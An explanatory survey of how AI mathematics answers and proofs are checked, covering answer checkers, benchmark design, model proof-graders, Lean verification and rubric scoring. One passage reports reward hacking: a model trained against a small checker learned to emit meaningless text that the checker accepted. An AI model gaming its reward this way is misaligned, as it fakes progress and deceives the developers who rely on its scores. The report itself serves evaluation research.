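| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues report a headline average of 86%, which matches VERL's average on the four mathematical sets. VERL's checker mainly compares text, while Hugging Face's Math-Verify parses the mathematics and averages 93%. On the mathematical sets, about 99% or more of the answers that each checker accepted were correct.

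False rejects distort a ranking when they affect some models more than others. Huang and colleagues found that the checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models. They attribute this to harder problems that only the stronger models solve, whose answers are also harder to check. Suppose one model solves 80% of the problems and the checker recognises 92% of its correct answers, while another solves 75% and the checker recognises 98%. Both would score about 73.5%, hiding the first model's five-point lead.

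A language model can use the question to work out that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. But small models can be unreliable on easy comparisons. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted only 78% of the correct answers on MATH, well below Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues therefore used Math-Verify to check every answer and a language model to recheck the rejected ones. On Skywork-OR1, adding a small model that Ma and colleagues had trained to check answers raised the share of correct answers accepted from 88% to 98%, and 98% of the accepted answers were correct.

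Ma and colleagues report a much wider gap between rules and models. On a sample of 50,000 answers, a checker based on Math-Verify agreed with Gemini 2.0 Flash 22.2% of the time, compared with 78.7% for their own model. But the sample contained only answers that Gemini had already judged correct, so the figures estimate sensitivity, assuming Gemini was right, and don't measure false accepts. A program that accepted every answer would have scored 100%. The answers also came from many subjects and included lists and phrases, which rules handle badly, and Ma and colleagues had trained their model on Gemini's verdicts. In a short training experiment, the resulting models had nearly the same average score in mathematics, 50.4% with the model-based checker and 50.0% with the rule-based one.

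In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (March 2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues examined answers that are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They found that Math-Verify could fail to match −4ni with −4in, or reject an infinite product whose index was m where the reference had n. To compare it with OpenAI's o3 as a checker, they sampled 200 answers on which the two disagreed, 100 accepted only by Math-Verify and 100 accepted only by o3. Two annotators judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both gave the same clear verdict.

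o3 was right about 158 of these (94%) and Math-Verify about the other 10. This is not o3's overall accuracy, because the sample leaves out every answer on which the two checkers agreed, including any that both got wrong.

The annotators judged that 93 of the 168 answers did not match the reference. Math-Verify correctly rejected at most 10 of these, so it wrongly accepted at least 83. It almost never made this error in Huang and colleagues' tests. False accepts may be more common with complex objects than with short answers, but their rate can't be estimated from this sample because Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately chose equal numbers of disagreements in each direction.

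Model-based checkers can also be inconsistent. When Aggarwal and colleagues had a model compare eight answers to the same question in pairs, it could judge that the first answer matched the second and the second matched the third, but that the first did not match the third.

A more serious problem arises when developers train a model against a checker, because the training rewards any answer the checker accepts, right or wrong. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small checker, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, and then used it to train another model. After about 450 rounds the rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the model's answers eventually fell steeply. The model had learned to submit meaningless text that the checker accepted. A similar run with a checker that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning showed no such failure. Accuracy on ordinary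 answers is thus a poor guide to how a checker will perform on answers from a model trained against it, and evaluators would do well to use a different checker from the one that supplied the rewards.

### Writing questions that are easy to check

Benchmark designers can also avoid awkward answers by changing the questions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) does this for IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems adapted from olympiads, which are mathematics competitions for school students. The benchmark has 100 problems each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory.

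| Original answer | New task | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| All powers of 2 and all odd numbers | Count the solutions from 2 to 2,000 | 1,009 |
| A list with 1 followed by 2,024 copies of 2,051,324 | Give the sum of the list | 4,151,879,777 |
| "It exists" | Find the smallest such number, for a slightly different equation | 3 |
| A proof that an angle is 45° | Give a third of the angle in degrees | 15 |

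The first new answer is 1,009, the total of the 10 powers of 2 from 2 to 1,024 and the 999 odd numbers from 3 to 1,999. This number is easy to compare and hard to guess, but it carries less information than the original answer. Any wrong set with 1,009 members would be marked correct, and a model that found the right set but miscounted it would get no credit. The change to the angle problem offers less protection against guessing, because a model could calculate the coordinates of one such figure, measure 45° and divide by three without proving anything.

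Luong and colleagues also changed names and numbers, reworded problems and added irrelevant details, so that models could not answer by recalling a published solution. Five models scored 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Some of that drop may have occurred because the changes made the problems harder, not because the models had memorised the original answers.

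The benchmark's automatic grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which itself extracts the final answer from the full solution and compares it with the reference answer. It is prompted to try to prove that the two answers are the same before concluding that they differ. For comparison, human experts graded 800 solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 517 | 8 |
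| Human rejects | 1 | 274 |

The grader agreed with the humans on 791 of the 800 solutions, or 98.9%. Its sensitivity was 98.5% and its specificity 99.6%. It put the accuracy of these solutions at 64.8%, while the humans put it at 65.6%, so its errors are too small to matter when comparing models whose accuracies differ by several points.

### What a correct final answer leaves untested

Even a perfect checker of final answers would not assess the rest of the solution. Luong and colleagues describe a problem that asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b. Substituting this into the equation gives a² = a + 20 and ab = 0, so b = 0 and a is 5 or −4. The function is increasing only when a = 5, and o3 concluded that g(x) = 5x was the unique solution.

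That is the correct answer, but o3 had not ruled out functions of any other form, which is the hard part of the problem. Checking only the final answer would give o3 full credit, but its solution would earn few or no points in a competition.

Models can also guess intelligently. If an answer is an integer from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right once in a thousand times, but a model rarely has to guess blindly. When asked for the largest product of three positive numbers that add up to 3, it may assume that the numbers are equal and correctly answer 1. It can also calculate a few small cases and extend the pattern. Mathematicians use the same methods to find conjectures, so a good guess shows some skill, though not that the model could justify the result. Graders have to read the solutions to find out how often right answers come with unsound proofs.

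Many problems have no short answer. One of Luong and colleagues' problems asks for a proof that √a + √b + √c ≥ 3√3(ab + bc + ca) for positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 1. The problem states the conclusion, so graders can only assess the argument. Authors can sometimes turn such a problem into one with a numerical answer, as with the 45° angle, but the new problem may be solvable without the proof. Benchmarks that score only final answers therefore leave out much of what mathematicians do.

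### FrontierMath and saturation

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in November 2024, checks final answers to very difficult unpublished problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often as an integer or a SymPy object. This avoids most of the problems with extracting and parsing answers.

The hardest tier, Tier 4, followed in July 2025. Most of its problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Each writer spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a problem with an automatically checkable answer.

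| Model | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 2 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last score to 98%, and OpenAI and Epoch AI call the tier saturated. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, so every problem in the tier has now been answered correctly at least once by some model.

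Version 2 has 41 private problems, and Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of them. If those problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate would run from about 87% to 99.9%. A better model could solve only one more problem.

Errors in the benchmark also matter more as scores approach 100%. When the best score was 5%, an error could go unnoticed among dozens of genuine failures, but now a single one could be the only reason a model misses a perfect score. Version 2, released in June 2026, corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. OpenAI had found more errors than expected, and Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records a fault in the program that graded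 one problem. After Epoch AI fixed it in January 2026, five configurations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 received credit for correct answers that the program had rejected.

Another concern is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the 28 private Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see with the 20 that it could not. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. This suggests that access did not help GPT-5.4 Pro, but it does not show whether access helped Astra.

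Saturation is strong evidence that models can find the answers to very hard problems of this kind, but weaker evidence about how they find them. At the launch of Tier 4, models had solved only three of the problems in all their runs combined, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem to be solved, could compare the methods because he read Astra's solution. He said that it was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

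Epoch AI has since added a benchmark that requires complete proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems selected from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the four other AI systems solved none.

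## Grading proofs and written reasoning

A grader has to read the whole proof, look for the first real gap, decide whether a short repair would fix it, and judge how much credit the rest deserves.

### One flawed proof and its marks

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. A model writes:

> Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, p₁, …, pₘ. Let N = 4p₁p₂…pₘ − 1. None of these primes divides N, because it would then also divide 1. So N is prime. But N leaves a remainder of 3 and is not on the list, which is a contradiction.

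The gap is in the sentence "So N is prime". Even if no prime on the list divides N, N can still be a product of other primes. For example, if the list is 3, 7 and 11, then N = 923 = 13 × 71.

The repair is short. N is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. If they all left 1, N would too, but it leaves 3. So at least one prime factor leaves 3, and that factor (71 in the example) is not on the list.

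The same sentence can be a fatal error in another proof. Suppose the problem had asked about primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and the model had used N = 4p₁p₂…pₘ + 1. If the list contains only 5, then N = 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors leave a remainder of 3. Adding a line can't fix this argument, which needs a different number, such as (2p₁p₂…pₘ)² + 1. A grader can find the gap in both proofs by noticing that N might not be prime, but has to do some mathematics to see that one proof is much worse than the other.

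An invented marking scheme for the original problem might look like this:

| Step | Points available | Points for this proof |
|---|---|---|
| Construct a number N that leaves a remainder of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Show that no prime on the list divides N | 1 | 1 |
| Show that N has a prime factor that leaves a remainder of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Derive the contradiction from that factor | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** |

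A pass/fail grader would give the proof the same result as a blank page. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) marks each problem from 0 to 7, and the proof would earn 3 points. The finer scale separates partial progress from none, but it also gives graders more to disagree about. An examiner who reads "So N is prime" as careless wording might give the proof 5 or 6.

Luong and colleagues use a simplified version of the IMO scale for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems that require full proofs. Their guidelines give 7 points for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for anything else, although the human experts could award any whole number. To test automatic graders, the researchers sorted the experts' marks into the same four categories, counting 4 to 6 points as "almost" and 1 to 3 as "partial". The proof above would be "partial", which converts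 back to 1 point, but one more point from the expert would have made it "almost", which converts back to 6.

### Correct answers with unsound proofs

Some solutions, like o3's to the functional equation in the last section, reach the right answer without a sound proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Its 13 judges, who had all competed at the IMO or reached the final stage of selection for it, marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. Their instructions allowed for minor omissions.

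The judges read the solutions that had reached the right answer on 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark that scores final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs in the corpus included a statement that the model had failed to solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

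Luong and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch. The table compares scores on IMO-AnswerBench, their final-answer benchmark, with the marks human experts gave for proofs on the basic and advanced halves of IMO-ProofBench.

| Model | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
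| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The three columns use different problems, so the drop from one column to the next partly reflects difficulty. Comparing models within a column avoids this. DeepSeek R1 and o3 scored almost the same on final answers but 26 percentage points apart on basic proofs. These models date from 2025 and their successors are far stronger, so the table is better evidence of how the two kinds of test differ than of what models can prove now.

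The two studies disagree about o3 and o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues found notably fewer sound proofs behind o3's correct answers than behind o4-mini's, but Luong and colleagues found that o3 earned more marks than o4-mini on both halves of IMO-ProofBench. The disagreement may arise because the studies used different problems and only Luong and colleagues gave partial credit. Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't estimate a model's proof score by subtracting a fixed amount from its final-answer score.

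Familiar problems can also inflate proof scores. Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on six published problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), but 11.1% on 18 new ones. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting, though six problems is a small sample and the new ones may have been harder.

### How well models judge proofs

Expert graders are expensive, so researchers have tested whether models can replace them. Dekoninck and colleagues had models grade 292 proofs from their corpus as pass or fail, without showing the models a reference solution. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs in a single attempt and on 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts.

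They compare this with a human figure of 90.4%, which is how often two judges agreed on the roughly 10% of the corpus that both had read. If each judge independently errs with probability p, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p ≈ 5%.

GPT-5's 89.3% measures its agreement with labels that contain such errors. If its accuracy is a, and its errors are independent of the judges', it should match the label with probability 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a). Setting this equal to 0.893 gives an accuracy of about 94%, compared with 95% for a human judge. Both estimates are probably too high. Most disagreements between judges happened because one of them missed an error in the proof, and if some of these errors are hard for everyone to spot, graders will sometimes miss the same one and agree.

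Older and smaller models did much worse. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a program that marked every proof wrong would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. Four of the models had written some of the proofs in the test, and three of them judged their own proofs least accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 91.6% of o3's proofs but only 79.4% of its own.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, asked whether cheaper models would do. He used IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 solutions to the advanced IMO-ProofBench problems, each with a mark from a human expert. The judges saw a reference solution and general grading instructions, but not the marking scheme for the problem. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. These are the results on a sample of 200 solutions:

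| Judge | Agreement on pass/fail | Cohen's kappa | Rank correlation with human marks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.65 | 0.70 | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | 0.68 | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | – | $0 |

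The sample is too small to rank the top four judges. GPT-OSS-120B's result was the best of four runs that averaged 85.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook it on the full benchmark. But the two best cheap judges were clearly not much worse than the expensive ones at deciding whether a proof passes, though the expensive ones were better at ranking proofs by quality.

Grayzel attributes the cheap models' success partly to the reference solution, and cites another study in which cheap judges without one trailed the best models by about 10%. In Dekoninck and colleagues' test, however, adding a reference changed accuracy by only −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points, and the weakest judge gained the most.

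Evaluators can make a panel of cheap judges stricter by requiring a unanimous vote. Across all 1,000 solutions, human experts had passed 74% of the proofs that a majority of three cheap judges passed, and 86% of those that all three passed. But the unanimous rule passed only 78% of the good proofs, compared with 91% for the majority rule.

### Why published results seem to conflict

Luong and colleagues report very good results for model graders on average marks and rather poor ones on individual solutions. Their automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. When models sorted individual solutions in IMO-GradingBench into the four categories, the most accurate model, o3, chose correctly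 54.0% of the time.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, also report weak results. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, choosing errors that should lose specific points under the marking schemes. The most common were logical gaps (35% of the planted-error labels) and misapplied theorems (23%). Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

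The researchers measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a four-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The experts reached 0.76 with each other, but no model reached 0.70, even when given the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Study | What the result compares | Extra information for the grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Pass/fail on single proofs | None | 89.3% agreement (GPT-5) |
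| Grayzel | Pass/fail on single proofs | Reference solution | 79.5% to 87.5% agreement |
| Luong and colleagues, IMO-ProofBench | Average marks of 14 models | Reference solution and guidelines | Correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Luong and colleagues, IMO-GradingBench | Four categories for single proofs | None | 54.0% correct at best |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 0–7 marks for single proofs with planted errors | Reference solution and marking scheme | Weighted kappa below 0.70 |
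| Ospanov and colleagues | The same | None | Weighted kappa of 0.53 at best |

Much of the conflict disappears once averages are separated from single proofs. Suppose a grader's error on one solution has a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on a seven-point scale. If the errors are independent, the error in an average over 30 problems has a standard deviation of only 2/√30 = 0.37 points. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation between the grader's averages and the true ones is

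1/√(1² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.94.

A grader can therefore be unreliable on individual proofs and still rank models well. A constant bias also doesn't affect correlation, so a grader that gave every proof one point too many would have the same correlation as one without that bias. On 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. Luong and colleagues recommend that human experts still check individual marks, because their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct but unconventional solutions.

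A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the marking scheme. Confusing "incorrect" with "partial" lowers its accuracy on the four-category test but not under pass/fail grading, where both count as fails. Luong and colleagues found that this was their automatic grader's most common mistake.

Extra information seems to help more with detailed marks than with pass/fail decisions. A capable judge may find a fatal error unaided, but the number of points each step earns depends on the marking scheme. In Ospanov and colleagues' tests, providing the reference and marking scheme raised the weighted kappa by only 0.06 on average, partly because some smaller models did worse with the extra material. GPT-5's kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.56.

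Planted errors may be especially hard to catch when the grader has a reference solution. The flawed solution can otherwise follow the reference closely, so a grader that mainly compares the two texts may miss the error. This would fit the graders' tendency to score too high. With the reference and marking scheme, GPT-5 gave about 1 point too many on average, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview about 1.4. But Ospanov and colleagues did not test the same graders on natural errors under the same conditions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

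The study's own grading method improved some models considerably. The model first writes a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair these defences are, spending more attempts on the marks that look promising. This raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa to 0.63, from 0.45 with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. The experts' kappa was 0.76, but the size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the study used only 48 solutions. The newest models in the study date from April 2026.

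The evidence supports using good model graders to compare models over many proofs and to make an initial pass/fail decision on single proofs. It gives much less support for relying on the exact mark a grader gives to one proof.

### How much an error should cost

A model and a human can find the same error in a proof and still disagree about the mark. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this in *When LLMs Help*, using 30 student submissions to a proof problem from a university computer science course. The problem had five parts that built on each other. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system based on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, each graded every part with the same criteria.

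The two humans gave the solution the same quality grade in 87% of cases, while the model agreed with the graduate assistant in 67% and with the undergraduate in 63%. In the first part, agreement was nearly universal. In the last part, the humans agreed on 93% of the submissions, but the model agreed with either of them on only 33%.

When the two humans disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model's grade differed from theirs, it had often found a real error but treated it as more serious than they did. It also deducted points for skipped steps that the course allowed, and sometimes for approaches that differed from the instructor's solution. Problems with several parts make these choices harder, because the grader has to decide whether a student should lose points again in a later part for an earlier mistake. The same question arises in the marking scheme for the prime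 number proof, which gives no point for the final contradiction because the step before it is missing. Another examiner could reasonably award that point and give the proof 4 instead of 3.

Telling a model to be more generous can bring its marks closer to a teacher's. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models grade 28 discrete mathematics exams, first with a strict prompt and then with one that rewarded partly correct ideas. The generous prompt reduced the average error for all six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the total score fell from 12.7 points to 8.0.

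However, the correlation between Gemini's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34 under the generous prompt. Its marks were closer to the right level but ranked the students less accurately. This may be because the prompt raised the marks of weak answers more than those of strong ones, narrowing the differences between them. With only 28 exams, chance could also explain much of the drop. The researchers added the generous prompt after noticing that the strict one was too harsh on the same kind of work, so the generous prompt's advantage may be smaller on a new exam with different graders.

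### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean, the formal language required in FrontierMath Erdős, removes the need to judge whether each step follows. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every proof. The kernel would reject the flawed proof above because the claim that N is prime would need its own proof, and none exists. It would give no partial credit for the correct steps.

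If the kernel works correctly, acceptance means that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and whatever axioms the proof uses, but the statement may not say what the author intended. An example on Lean's website defines a prime as a number n > 1 that has no divisor k with 1 < k < n, and then proves that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor.

If somebody forgot the condition that n is greater than 1, then 1 would count as prime, because there are no numbers between 1 and 1 that could divide it. The theorem would then have a one-line proof, since 1 divides everything. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but it would establish nothing about what mathematicians call primes.

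The statement of a theorem can go wrong in the same way. "Infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4" can be correctly restated as "for every n, there is a prime p greater than n that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4". Without the words "greater than n", the statement only claims that one such prime exists, and the number 3 is enough to prove it.

A reader therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the intended theorem. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. An author who takes the definition of a prime from a widely used library is also less likely to get it wrong than one who writes their own. Lean has a large library of verified mathematics, Mathlib, which Taylor (2026) gives in *Lean for the working mathematician* as his main reason for using the language.

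Comparing the formal statement with the original problem matters more when an AI system also writes the statement. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom's system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate program verifies every step. That program cannot check whether the Lean statement matches the original problem.

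Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a small example of how often descriptions of proofs go wrong. The website checked whether each of the 26 Lean files behind its own mathematical claims matched the claim on the page, compiled, used only the stated axioms and passed a second kernel. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. One website's files are not a representative sample.

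The question about axioms is needed because an author can add an axiom that asserts the theorem, and the kernel will accept a proof that uses it. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, so anyone who checks can easily detect this.

The kernel can also contain bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean, which he created, now comes with four additional kernels, so several programs can check the same proof. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude models wrote one of these, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. If standard set theory is consistent, this proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's own logic, but not bugs in the compiler or other software that runs it. Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless told to. When an AI-written Lean proof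 of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

Until recently, models were much worse at writing formal proofs than proofs in ordinary language. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two on problems from the Putnam, a university competition. In 2025, the best specialised Lean model they considered solved less than 19% of the full benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of a sample. A more elaborate Lean system had reached 50%. In November 2026, Taylor wrote that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could verify their own papers in Lean.

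### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most new proofs are still written in ordinary language, sometimes with Lean code attached. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

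The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, patching proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. A spokesperson said that the company fixes errors where it can and withdraws papers that it cannot repair. Examiners also distinguish small gaps from fatal ones, but they can give partial credit for the other steps in a failed proof, while a paper whose central argument fails gets none.

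About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers did. This is only weak evidence that the code prevented errors, because all three papers failed due to a single mistake. If that mistake was equally likely to occur in any manuscript, there was a 55% chance that it would occur in one without code.

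According to the blog post, Lean code is a valuable signal, but AI-generated code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. As of mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release. For the roughly 325 manuscripts with code, mathematicians can concentrate on what the code states and which axioms it uses, but somebody needs to read the whole proof for each of the other 400 or so.

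## Scoring answers by rubric

The marking scheme for the proof about primes divided seven points among four steps. A rubric applies the same idea to answers with no fixed correct form, such as medical advice or a business report. The grader decides whether the answer meets each of several criteria, rather than how good it is as a whole, and a formula turns these yes-or-no decisions into a score.

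### Writing and weighting the criteria

Experts, language models or both can write the criteria. Physicians wrote those for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, a language model drafted a rubric for each case from the original physician's reply. Physicians then pointed out missing criteria and wrong weights, and the drafting continued until they had no more changes. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a language model follows a list of rules to write three to six criteria per question. Each criterion must state the actual value, as in "cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" rather than "mentions the creatinine value".

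Specific criteria seem to work better than generic ones. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions, using three kinds of rubric and three judge models. With a single generic rubric, how often the correct answer scored higher depended heavily on the judge. The judges differed much less when the criteria named particular facts. When the researchers removed those factual criteria, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

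Each criterion has a weight, and a harmful statement can have a negative one. HealthBench's weights run from −10 to +10. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and mⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

score = Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ / (sum of the positive weights).

The denominator leaves out the negative weights because a perfect answer earns all the positive points and incurs no penalties. A bad answer can score below zero.

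### One answer under two rules

Suppose somebody asks, "My father takes warfarin and his back hurts. Can he take ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. A model replies:

> No, he should avoid ibuprofen. Taken with warfarin, it can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. If he notices black stools or unusual bruising, he should get medical help straight away.

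An invented rubric for this question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Names two warning signs of bleeding | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks what other medicines he takes | +3 | No | 0 |
| Says that an occasional ibuprofen tablet is safe | −8 | No | 0 |

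The weighted average is 21/24, or 87.5%. Under an "all must pass" rule, the answer has to meet every positive criterion and avoid every negative one. This answer scores zero because the model did not ask about other medicines.

If the model had added that an occasional ibuprofen tablet is safe, the weighted average would have dropped to 13/24, or 54%. That still seems high for an answer that contradicts its own main warning. The all-must-pass rule doesn't distinguish the two versions, because both score zero. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the coding evaluations in Artificial Analysis's index, uses a compromise in which the score drops to zero only if the answer fails certain checks, called blocking checks. If the negative criterion above were blocking, the first answer would keep its 87.5% and the second would score zero.

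All-must-pass scoring makes sense when one mistake ruins the result, but it magnifies grading errors. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 3% of criteria as unmet, and a model gives perfect answers to questions with ten criteria each. The model's weighted average would be 97%, but only about 74% of its answers (0.97¹⁰) would pass. Splitting one criterion into two also makes the test harder, even if the rubric asks for the same content.

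*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) shows the gap between the two rules in real results. It tests 22 models on five medical benchmarks. In one of these, PhysicianBench, agents work through 100 cases in a simulated patient record system. Programs and rubrics check 670 checkpoints in total, and a model completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. The middle column below comes from the paper's failure rates for each type of checkpoint.

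| Model | Checkpoints passed | Cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 80% | 33% |

A lead of about 10 points in checkpoints becomes a lead of 29 points in completed cases. If Fable's failures had been spread randomly, it would have completed only about half the cases (its checkpoint pass rate of 0.907 to the power of 6.7, the average number of checkpoints per case). It did better because its failures were often in the same case.

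CHI-Bench, also from 2026, tests office work in American healthcare. Its 75 cases cover requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment, reviewing such requests for the insurer, and coordinating patients' care. An agent follows an operations handbook, and a run succeeds only if it passes both the programmatic checks and the rubric. In the Collaboration's tests, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the highest score, 25.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 16.0%. These figures don't show how much of the work the models finished in the failed cases. GDP.pdf applies the same strict rule to 100 questions from ten professional domains.

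### HealthBench and the physicians behind it

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a judge model, originally GPT-4.1, marks the reply against each criterion that applies to that conversation. Some criteria apply to a single conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria cover general matters such as when to refer somebody to emergency care.

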